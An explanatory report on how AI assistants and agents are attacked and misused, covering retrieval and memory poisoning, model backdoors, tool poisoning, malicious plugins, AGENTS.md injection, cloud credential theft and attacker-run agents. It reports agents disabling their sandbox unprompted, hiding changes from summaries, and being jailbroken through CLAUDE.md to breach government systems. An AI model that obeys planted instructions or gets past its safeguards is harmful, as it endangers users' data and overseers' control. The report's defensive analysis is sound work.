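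Newer defences act on the retrieved passages. Some filter out passages that disagree with the others or with the model's own knowledge. RobustRAG, one of the five defences that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, splits the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and takes a vote. This works if the attacker controls only a few of the passages. In the table above, the attacker controls four of the five and would win the vote. All five defences reduced the success rate of attacks that used a single planted document, but each let some through in some settings. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which covered 13 attacks, found that defences combining several methods did best but only partly reduced the attacks' effect.

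Even these reductions may overstate how well the defences work. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison and with and without a defence. They found that a defence can stop some attacks while causing the attacker's answer to appear on questions where it had not appeared before. If an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 questions, a defence that stops 25 of those but introduces five new failures cuts the success rate to 20%, a figure that hides the five new failures. Most studies also check only whether the false answer appears somewhere in the reply, so a reply that mentions the false account number in order to warn about it would count as a success for the attacker. Zou and colleagues found similar rates when they checked their own results by hand, but Dahal and Xiong found that changing the criterion can change which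 defence ranks best.

### Falsehoods, instructions and training data

A PoisonedRAG text contains a false statement but no instruction, and the model uses it as the developer intended it to use any retrieved document, as a source for its answer. An attacker could instead plant an instruction, for example to forward contracts whenever anyone asks about suppliers. This is an indirect prompt injection delivered through the search.

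A planted falsehood affects only questions that it helps to answer, though the damage can be serious if an agent then pays the wrong account. A planted instruction can cause actions that have nothing to do with the question, but models can be trained to recognise it and filters can look for it. Zou and colleagues also planted instructions to give the false answer, which succeeded 62%, 93% and 71% of the time on the three datasets. These rates were lower than those for falsehoods, partly because the search returned fewer of the instructions on two of the datasets. The gap would probably be wider with newer models. Choi and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent followed almost none of the instructions planted in its data, but a model that has learned to ignore instructions in documents still has to rely on most of what documents contain.

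Both kinds of planted text leave the model unchanged. Training-data poisoning alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by adding examples to the data it learns from. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the resulting hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. If a certain trigger appears, the model does what the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally.

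In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by Northeastern University and Microsoft, shows how this can work with coding agents. The attacker fine-tunes a small open model on coding tasks and publishes it for download. Some of the training examples contain a trigger inside a tool result, followed by a harmful command. When a victim's agent later reads a file containing the trigger, the model outputs the command and the agent program runs it.

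Syros and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on code projects outside the training data. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the command ran and had its intended effect in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and the command. With one for every two, it did so in 84% to 95%. Further training on ordinary tasks did not remove the backdoor, and the highest rate rose to 96.2%. This training also made the smaller model score higher than the clean original on one of two coding benchmarks, which gives people a reason to download the backdoored model.

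These are large doses of poisoned data, and the attacker controlled the entire training process, so the experiment is better evidence about the risk of downloading models from strangers than about the risk of someone adding a few malicious pages to a large developer's training data. The backdoor also depended on the model writing in its reasoning that it had noticed the trigger. Without that step, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less, so a monitor that reads the reasoning might catch this version.

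An attacker with access to a model's finished weights can plant a backdoor without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) introduced a technique, Lazarus, that does this by editing fewer than ten neurons. The edited neurons are rarely active, so the model still passes ordinary safety tests. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen attackers use it. The company advises comparing every model with the original weights, because ordinary training changes weights broadly, while these edits change a few weights a great deal.

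Once a company deletes a planted document and its vector, the next search will no longer find it. If the model itself is poisoned, the company has to replace it, because cleaning the document store will not help.

### Memory poisoning

Many assistants save notes between conversations, such as a user's job title or preferred style of reply. The model usually writes these notes by calling a tool, so an attacker can try to trigger the call with text that the model reads. For example, an employee might ask an office assistant to summarise a web page with a hidden line telling the assistant to remember to send copies of all supplier correspondence to a certain address. If the model saves the note, the program adds it to the context of later conversations, where it looks like something the employee requested. The note remains after the employee closes the web page, or deletes the email if the line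 came in one.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) compare such attacks to malware and call the prompts behind them "promptware". They borrow the term "persistence" from conventional security, where it means an intruder's ability to remain after the first break-in, and divide it into two kinds.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the injected text sits in documents, emails or calendar invitations and returns to the context only when a search or another tool fetches it. Examples include the planted bank details and Morris II, an experimental worm that spreads through stored email. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text sits in the assistant's long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", and enters every later conversation whatever the user asks.

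The second kind guarantees only that the text is in the context. The model may still ignore it, so Brodt and colleagues go too far when they write that this kind guarantees reactivation. The two kinds are also harder to tell apart when an assistant searches its saved notes and loads only the relevant ones, because its memory then works like a small document store.

The table of 36 incidents and studies in *The Promptware Kill Chain* marks nine as retrieval-dependent and six as retrieval-independent. In a September 2024 attack called SpAIware, a web page planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that kept leaking the user's data. In a demonstration a month later, a web page stored a note in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly fetch new instructions from GitHub, so the attacker could change them without altering the memory again.

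ZombieAgent, from January 2026, reached ChatGPT through an email or a file, saved itself in the long-term memory, sent out data and copied itself onward. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages and count five in ZombieAgent, compared with two or three in the attacks of 2023. This count does not measure how often the attack succeeds. ZombieAgent is good evidence that a memory attack can both persist and spread, but weak evidence about the risk to an ordinary user.

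### When marketing becomes an attack

A laptop maker might publish a page headed "Which laptop is best for a small office?" with a short paragraph below that recommends its own model. Like a PoisonedRAG text, the page repeats a likely question and follows it with the answer its author wants. The paragraph is complete in itself, so it would also still make sense after chunking. Most people would call this marketing, and companies have written pages to rank highly in search engines for decades.

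The technical definition of retrieval poisoning does not separate attacks from honest content. Zou and colleagues list answers that favour a particular brand among an attacker's possible goals, alongside false news about a company's finances. Their formula measures the share of questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer, whether or not that answer is true, so an honest page of frequently asked questions would also score points.

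Truth alone does not determine whether a claim is part of an attack either. A false claim on the maker's own website is false advertising, which the law could deal with long before AI assistants existed. An accurate claim can still be part of an attack if the maker plants it in a customer's internal wiki, where it looks like the customer's own assessment.

A better test is whether the text gains authority its author does not have, as in prompt injection. A product recommendation on its maker's website is the maker's opinion, and a reader who can see the source can discount it. The same text becomes an attack when the maker presents it as an independent review or slips it into an encyclopedia article. A hidden line that tells the assistant to recommend the maker, or to remember it as a preferred supplier, is also an attack, because it takes over the user's decision. Google's web scan found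 site owners already trying to promote their businesses through hidden instructions.

The assistant's developer is partly responsible when the assistant repeats the maker's claim as its own conclusion without naming the source, because this gives the claim more authority even if the maker used no trick.

A source that dominates the results through volume is a difficult case. If the context has room for five passages, a maker could fill it with five accurate, signed pages from its own site, each written for the same question. Each page is open about its source, but the model would never read a competitor's page or an independent review, and a vote among the passages would unanimously favour the maker. This is closer to spam than to intrusion, and the most direct remedy is to limit how many passages one source can supply. That limit would also help against PoisonedRAG if the system can tell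 who wrote each passage.

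## Hijacked agents

If a planted note gives the wrong bank account for a company's laptop supplier, a chatbot can only pass the number on to an employee, who may check it before paying. An agent with a payment tool can send the money itself, because the program around the model carries out any valid tool call, whatever text led the model to write it. An attacker who steers a victim's agent this way has hijacked it.

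### Permissions and identity

A hijacked agent lets the attacker use only the tools the agent already has. In August 2026 Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and the web hosting company Vercel that let forged tool calls run without the model deciding to make them. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), the harm depended on what each agent could already do, so an agent with no sensitive tools was useless to an attacker. All three companies released fixes, but in early August Strands, an open-source kit for building agents, still had a similar shortcut around the model.

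Some agents borrow the login of the person they work for, as the office assistant does. An attacker using the hidden line in the supplier's email could then reach the employee's contracts but not a colleague's salary records, and the employee would appear in the mail log as the sender of the contracts. Other agents have their own account, shared by everyone who uses them. That account needs enough access for every user's requests, so a hijacker may reach more than any single user could.

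Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise that an agent should never be able to fetch a record its user could not open in the ordinary application. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) outlines a method AWS has published for doing this. Each request carries the user's identity, and the database rejects anything outside that user's permissions. A hijacker is then limited to one person's access, which can still be extensive if that person is, for example, a finance director.

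An attacker may not need to find an existing agent. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that secures AI agents, found that a link could create one in OpenAI's Workspace Agents. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* explains that the link's address contained instructions, which ChatGPT ran automatically when a logged-in employee clicked the link. The new agent used the email and file connections that the employee had already authorised, so no consent screen appeared. It set every permission requirement to "Never ask" and checked the employee's inbox every five minutes for new orders from the attacker.

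### Three conditions for data theft

In 2025, Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, used the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: reading untrusted input, accessing private data, and sending data out. Rittenhouse and Johnson use the same three conditions and advise developers never to let one component meet them all.

The office assistant meets all of them because it opens email from strangers, searches the employee's files and sends messages. Its developer could remove any one of these abilities.

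The developer could block untrusted input. If the assistant cannot open email from outside the company, the hidden line never reaches the context window. But then it cannot find the delivery date, which is only in the supplier's email. Company files also contain plenty of outside text, such as supplier brochures and CVs, so the developer would need to know where every document came from.

**No private data.** Suppose the assistant can open emails from this supplier and nothing else. The model may still follow the hidden line and search for contracts, but it will find none. The employee gets the date and the IT team gets its note. The attacker could still make the assistant send the IT team a false message in the employee's name. Also, if the employee asked the assistant to check the delivery date against the contract, it could no longer do so.

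The attacker needs a way to get the data out. If the messaging tool accepts only colleagues' addresses, it can't forward the contracts to an outsider. The employee's request still works because the IT team is inside the company. In this example, removing this condition causes the least disruption, but the messaging tool may not be the only way out. A tool that opens web pages can leak data in the address it requests. An image link in the assistant's reply can do the same when the image loads on the employee's screen, and a tool run by another company receives whatever the model sends it.

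Removing a condition stops theft but not every kind of harm. An assistant that can't send data out can still delete files or approve an invoice. Coding agents are especially hard to restrict because they read other people's code, work on a machine that holds the developer's credentials and usually have a command line with internet access.

### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a tool's description, output or files. Tool descriptions from an MCP server suit this well because they are in the context window before the user asks for anything.

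Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* gives the example of an attack on a chief financial officer's AI assistant. A malicious server offers a tool whose description directs the agent to call it at the end of every interaction, with the user's request and the agent's answer as inputs. The tool saves both to the attacker's storage. Because the data leaves through the tool call, a rule against messaging outside addresses would not stop it.

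Such instructions can stop working in a long task. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a malicious tool posing as a translator. The tool's description told the agent to use it whenever a certain piece of garbled text appeared, and the researchers placed that text at different points in a 20-round task. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, never called the tool. A larger version called it in some early rounds, but soon almost never did. When the researchers started the small model's reasoning with the words "Given the corrupted text", it called the tool about 90% of the time or more in every round. Their own attack searches for garbled text that makes the model write words like these by itself.

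The decline therefore reflects a weakness in simple tool poisoning that a skilled attacker can fix. The Qwen-2.5 models are much weaker than those in current commercial agents, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products.

### Malicious tools and plugins

An add-on can also do harm through its code. MCP servers and plugins often come from the same public registries as ordinary software packages. So do agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. As *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) points out, they inherit the registries' old problems, including malicious uploads and stolen maintainer accounts.

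Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, studied what the code of a malicious tool could do. A tool normally does not see the conversation unless the model passes it in, but it runs with the agent's access to the computer's files. These often include the agent's memory, its document store and a file of passwords and keys. Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours:

- **Confidentiality (five):** sending the conversation to the attacker, saving it locally for later theft, sending local files, searching for credentials, and misusing those credentials.
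- **Integrity (four):** inserting false records into the agent's memory or document store, deleting files, deleting database records, and downloading a malicious program.
- **Availability (four):** hogging the processor, hogging the graphics chips, delaying replies, and encrypting the agent's files.

Most of these are familiar from traditional malware, and the last is a small-scale version of ransomware. The new part is mainly the targets, especially the agent's memory and document store.

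Hu and colleagues then had coding models write such tools. Their program ran each tool in a test environment to confirm that it caused the intended harm, rejected near-copies of earlier tools and had the model try again when a tool failed. It produced 100 tools for each behaviour, 1,300 in all. Safety training did not stop any of the models they tried from writing these tools, and a working tool cost one to three cents to generate with the commercial models. Hu and colleagues also inserted the harmful code into 5,727 real tools from public directories. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all still did their advertised job.

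Several scanners then examined the results. VirusTotal checks a file with many antivirus engines, while Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in source code. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup use a language model to inspect agent tools. The first two columns of this table average the results for the 13 behaviours, and the third covers 1,147 code repositories of harmless tools.

| Scanner | Purpose-built malicious tools missed | Real tools with added malicious code missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
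|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | almost 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Any of the above | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal's result is unsurprising, since these were new programs for which no signature existed. Using all the scanners together catches far more malicious tools but also raises many false alarms. If 100 of every 10,000 tools on a platform were malicious, the combination would catch about 92 of them and also flag about 6,500 harmless tools. Even the 92 overstates how well the scanners detect malicious code. Hu and colleagues note that scanners which flag many harmless tools will also flag many malicious ones built from those tools, whether or not they detect the added code.

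Hu and colleagues argue that malicious tools differ from traditional malware because an agent starts them during a task, and because they abuse trust, whereas malware often exploits a software flaw. The second difference does not apply to trojans, which have always relied on people installing them willingly.

Plugins can run commands without going through the model. Many agent programs support hooks, which are commands that the program runs automatically when a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a harmless plugin and later releases an update that adds a hook. They tested seven agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, assuming the victim had installed the plugin and received the update. In 77% of 1,000 runs, the hook did what the attacker wanted. Microsoft Defender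 detected none of the malicious files, and three other checks together missed 47.5%. The malicious hook is traditional malware that runs through an agent program, and because the model never sees the command, training it to resist prompt injection cannot help.

### Instructions compared with code

Ox Security, which sells tools for checking software components, analysed 542,207 components between July and October 2026 to find out which kind of add-on attack is more common. The components were JavaScript packages from npm, Python packages from PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16% ran code on installation or import. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 0% ran code on installation or import. Ox also found instructions to send data out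 in 44% of flagged skills, and must have counted these separately from prompt injection, since the share is larger.

The figures support Ox's claim that attackers no longer need malicious code in some of these ecosystems. But the zero for skills probably reflects the format, because a skill is mainly text and usually has no installation step that could run code. The percentages are shares of flagged components, so they do not show how common malicious servers and skills are overall.

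Ox found that 82% of the servers were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no earlier clean version to compare them with. Publishing a harmless release and following it with a harmful update, as Li and colleagues tested, does not seem to be the usual approach. About two-thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's machines, where customers cannot inspect the code.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

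In October 2026 Forever Security, whose software monitors coding agents on its customers' computers, stopped one customer's agent from installing an npm package called function-color. The package belonged to a malicious campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, could not find the install instruction in the customer's code. It came from a text file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

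Developers use AGENTS.md files to tell coding agents how a project works, for example how to run its tests. Agents look for the file in their working folder and treat it as the developer's instructions. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads without asking, so a web page can put an AGENTS.md file in the agent's working folder without a click if that is also the browser's download folder. Operating systems ask for confirmation before opening a downloaded program, but not before opening plain text.

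According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file targeted OpenAI's Codex. Codex refuses a short request to install the package, so it helped that the file was 13 kilobytes long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, which includes the Downloads folder once the user has worked there.

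Weizman and Samet reproduced the attack by opening Codex in the folder and giving it an unrelated task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex added a new tool server to its own settings and installed the package that the file named before starting the task. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once on an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would also run the attacker's command.

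Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. The file asked the agent to save a small settings change, presented as a company's internal gateway, which sent Claude Code's requests to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but the attack worked about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, and when the researchers reused a captured token, Anthropic's service treated them as the victim. Their server could also pose as the model the next time Claude Code started in that folder and tell the agent to run commands outside its sandbox, the environment that normally limits what it can reach. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers ran code within the same session.

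The evidence that the attack works comes from a company that sells protection against it. There is only one known victim, and Forever stopped that victim's agent in time. The conditions for the attack are common, though. About half of Forever's customers sometimes run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 Claude Code starts there.

OpenAI and Anthropic could make their agents harder to hijack, although Weizman and Samet say the companies have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Codex already has a list of trusted folders, and OpenAI could keep the Downloads folder off it. Either company could also require a person to approve any change to the agent's own settings.

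NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a related attack, in which a malicious code library wrote an AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. The file told the agent to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and to leave this out of its summary. In response to the report, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library. That is reasonable, since the library's author could already run code on the machine. It does not cover the Downloads case, because a web page cannot do that until an agent reads its file.

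The attacker also does not need a compromised library if the agent works on a public project. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, found that Codex in its non-interactive mode carried out instructions from AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request. An attacker could add a line to that file in a public repository and wait for someone to run the agent there.

Documentation can have the same effect even when no attacker wrote it. Some websites publish files called llms.txt to help AI agents read their pages. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes how researchers searched 6,214 domains and found 120 such files that pointed to unregistered software packages or domain names. They registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when installed. The first report from inside a Fortune 500 company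 arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

### AgentCorruption

The office assistant and the coding agents put one person's data at risk. On 8 October 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, a chain of flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service on which companies run their own agents. The flaws let an attacker move from one agent to all the others in a company's account. The publication coincided with a talk at the SecTor security conference in Toronto, according to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026).

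ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), a machine-written summary of The Decoder's report, describes the chain:

1. The attacker writes to an agent that anyone can reach, such as a public customer-service agent, and gets it to open an internal AWS address with its web tool.
2. The address belongs to the metadata service, from which software on an AWS machine collects its own temporary credentials. The agent passes these credentials to the attacker.
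3. The attacker uses them from outside. By default, the role behind them could read, change and delete every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region (AWS divides its data centres into geographical regions).
4. The attacker downloads the other agents' code, reads their private conversations, sends them requests and writes to their long-term memory.

Only the first two steps need a language model. After that, the attacker has working credentials and can use AWS's ordinary interfaces, as in any cloud intrusion. The first two steps also have an older equivalent, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a web server into fetching an internal address. Here, the attacker used a prompt to make an agent fetch the address.

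AWS's response took about ten months. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that Zenity told AWS about the vulnerability in December 2025. The older version of the metadata service answered any simple request. By February 2026, AWS had moved AgentCore entirely to a newer version, which first requires a token that a tool for opening web pages usually cannot obtain. But the excessive permissions remained until at least September.

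Others had reported those permissions in the meantime. In April, Unit 42 showed that an attacker could use a compromised agent's role to download the code of other agents and of unrelated software across the account. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* quotes AWS's answer that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". That is sound advice, but developers get these roles by default, and few people review a setting that already works.

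The February fix closed one route to the credentials, but in September the security company BeyondTrust published another. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, a specially written package name could run commands in AgentCore's code sandbox and read the credentials of any role attached to it. AWS needed a second fix because the first could be bypassed. The damage again depended on the role's permissions, so narrowing those does more than blocking each new route. AWS has since tightened the defaults significantly, according to Le Fil IA's *Un seul prompt a suffi à détourner tous les agents IA* (2026). ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that AWS also announced a service in December that gives every agent its own verifiable identity and credentials.

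### What approval prompts can catch

Many agents ask a person for approval before taking a risky step. How much this helps depends on what the request shows and when it appears.

Some permission prompts appear only once, before the agent has done anything. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a second Forever study, in which a malicious project could read the rest of the disk, including login keys, after a single click on one of its files. The attack worked in Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project folder. However, Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

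Weizman says that refusing trust makes the tool unusable, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". This is an impression, not a measurement. Whether or not everyone does, a developer who trusts a folder cannot know what a file inside it will do later.

Approval prompts for a particular action come at a better moment, but they may show too little of the action. In the same study, a web page displayed a "Start setup" button in the coding tool Cursor, with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the first attempt, so the agent disabled the sandbox and ran the command again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw three weeks after Forever reported it.

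An approval prompt can also show the exact command without telling the developer much. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack called Friendly Fire. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) explains that researchers added a script to an open-source library and recommended it in the README file as a security check. The script launched a hidden malicious program. When a developer asked Claude Code or Codex to test the library's security, the agent ran the script. Both agents were in optional modes that automatically approve commands that look safe, so no prompt appeared. A prompt might not have helped much, because the developer would have seen a request to run a security check during a security test.

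Approving an agent's steps one at a time can miss a harmful combination. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the agents that AI companies use on their own code projects. One agent ran a command that looked safe and then, as its settings allowed, publicly posted the output, which contained secrets. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged says neither decision was wrong on its own. Software approved these steps, but a person who sees one command at a time would face the same difficulty. Anthropic paid Meged for each finding and patched it, and Meged then found another way through. Google gave its advisory the highest severity score and called its fix an "Update to the Trust Model", which Meged thought a more accurate description of the problem.

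An agent can also warn its owner too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an agent with access to Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs hid encoded instructions in an email, and Manus ran the code while decoding it and notified the owner only afterwards. The attack no longer works.

A useful confirmation prompt for the office assistant would appear before the message is sent, and the program would build it from the tool call itself, not from the model's description of the action. An employee who had asked only about laptops would see an unfamiliar outside address and the names of three contracts, and would have good reason to refuse. The same prompt would do little against agent data injection. If a forged message from the head of IT had supplied a new address for the team, the prompt would show that address beside a harmless note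 about a delivery date, and the employee would have no reason to doubt it.

The frequency of approval prompts also matters, because an employee who has to approve every note to a colleague will soon stop reading them. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending high-impact actions to a person for approval, however confident the system is, and letting low-impact ones run. The office assistant would then ask before sending any message outside the company, but not before sending the note to the IT team.

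## Attackers' own agents, and malware that uses models

Approval prompts depend on the person at the keyboard wanting to prevent harm. An attacker who runs the agent approves its actions and chooses its tools. The company under attack may not use AI, and the attacker still has to get in through a stolen login or a flaw in the company's software.

### What the banned accounts asked for

Much of the public evidence on misused agents comes from the companies that sell the models, because they can read the requests. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done with Claude, and matched the summaries to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

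Most attackers used Claude for preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used it to develop malware, and a similar share used it to disguise files. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. The others may have moved through networks without Claude, but Anthropic sees only the work that attackers give to Claude.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. A more usual formula multiplies such factors, so an attacker with working malware but no known victim would score zero. The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique distinguished high-risk attackers as clearly. The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with risk (0.27, where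 1 would be a perfect match).

The link with lateral movement is partly a result of the scoring method, which gives more weight to harmful activities, including lateral movement. The plain counts are stronger evidence. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher also rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many attackers use AI or to learn what attackers running open models on their own machines do.

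Between July 2025 and June 2026, staff at Sophos, a security company that monitors its customers' networks, tagged 86 cases as involving AI and confirmed that attackers had used it in 34 of them. The true number is probably higher, because investigators usually can't tell from malware whether a model helped write it.

### GTG-1002

One group in Anthropic's study, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, scored the full 100. Anthropic first described the group's espionage campaign in November 2025. The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, which comes with security-testing tools, and connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools set up as MCP servers. The model could call a network scanner much as the office assistant calls its file search. According to Guru and colleagues, the agent carried out reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data theft, and chose many of the steps itself. The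 group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, and several low-risk attackers in the study used more. The techniques were ordinary, but the software around the model was new and let one agent carry an intrusion from stage to stage without a person directing each step.

The evidence for that is thin. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from a security company, notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file hashes that other defenders could look for in their logs. Independent researchers disputed the account for that reason, and only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the campaign. The study of banned accounts doesn't settle the matter because it also comes from Anthropic. The missing indicators are little reason to think Anthropic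 invented the campaign, but outsiders have to take its word for how much the agent did alone.

### The breach of nine Mexican agencies

The evidence is better for a later case. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code. Researchers recovered a record of 34 sessions from servers the attacker controlled. In those sessions, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts and the agent ran 5,317 commands.

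That is about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. The agent did most of the typing, but a person directed it throughout. The operator also sent stolen data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis and used the results to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that the attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws and took up to 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records. These figures come from Gambit Security, the Israeli startup that uncovered the breach.

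Claude refused at first, and there are two accounts of how the attacker got past the refusals. According to press reports, the attacker claimed to be working on a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Check Point Research says the attacker changed method and pasted a long cheat sheet for security testers into CLAUDE.md. Claude Code loads this file at the start of every session, so the attacker had to set it up only once. Both accounts may be true. After the attacker gained full control of a civil registry server, the agent copied the password file and tidied up timestamps without being asked.

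This is the same kind of instruction file that an attacker planted in a Downloads folder to hijack a victim's Codex. In the Mexican case, the attacker wrote the file for their own agent. It is a jailbreak because it overcame Claude's refusals and no text from an outsider was involved.

Check Point Research concludes that the techniques in such cases predate AI, and that the changes are in speed, scale and how much one person can know. In this case, one operator attacked nine agencies in under two months, which would normally suggest a team.

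### Spread to other attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigates. One affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, so they are not typical.

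Stolen accounts make this harder to monitor because the activity looks to the provider like a paying customer's. Criminals now collect keys for AI services alongside other passwords, and one of the ShinyHunters attackers used a victim's key to run further attacks for about three weeks.

A Russian espionage group described in the same report used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until nothing flagged it. Malware authors have long done this by hand, spending time on each new detection. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker could now, at least in theory, evade detections faster than defenders write them.

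Rebuilding malware rapidly doesn't always evade detection. Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, examined seven versions of the FunkSec ransomware built within six days, and its researchers suspected from the pace that a model had helped. The company's products classified all seven as malware and raised an alert for every one that ran. This is consistent with the Russian group's case, because that group tested its malware against security products before using it, and nothing indicates that FunkSec's developer did.

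Researchers also disagree about which attackers benefit most from models. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and in its study of banned accounts, technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. Cisco Talos, Cisco's research team, examined records of prompts that attackers had left on computers and found that novices mostly produced buggy malware, while skilled attackers got more out of the models. Anthropic's score measures how worrying a request is, including its potential impact, but does not predict whether the attack will succeed, so an unskilled attacker could score highly with malware that does not work.

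### Malware that calls a model

Some malware sends prompts to AI models. Assured (2025) summarises examples from Google's threat researchers, including PromptSteal, which Russian government hackers used against Ukraine in 2025 to collect data from Windows computers. PromptSteal asks an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to write commands for it instead of carrying a full set. It reaches the model through the online service of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

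The commands can differ from one run to the next, so a signature for one command may miss others. But the program that requests them is an ordinary file, which antivirus software can recognise once someone has analysed it. The malware also depends on a service that can refuse to answer.

QuietVault is a credential stealer that takes GitHub and npm login tokens, then looks for AI command-line tools on the infected computer. If it finds one, it prompts the tool to search for more secrets, and publishes what it finds in a public GitHub repository.

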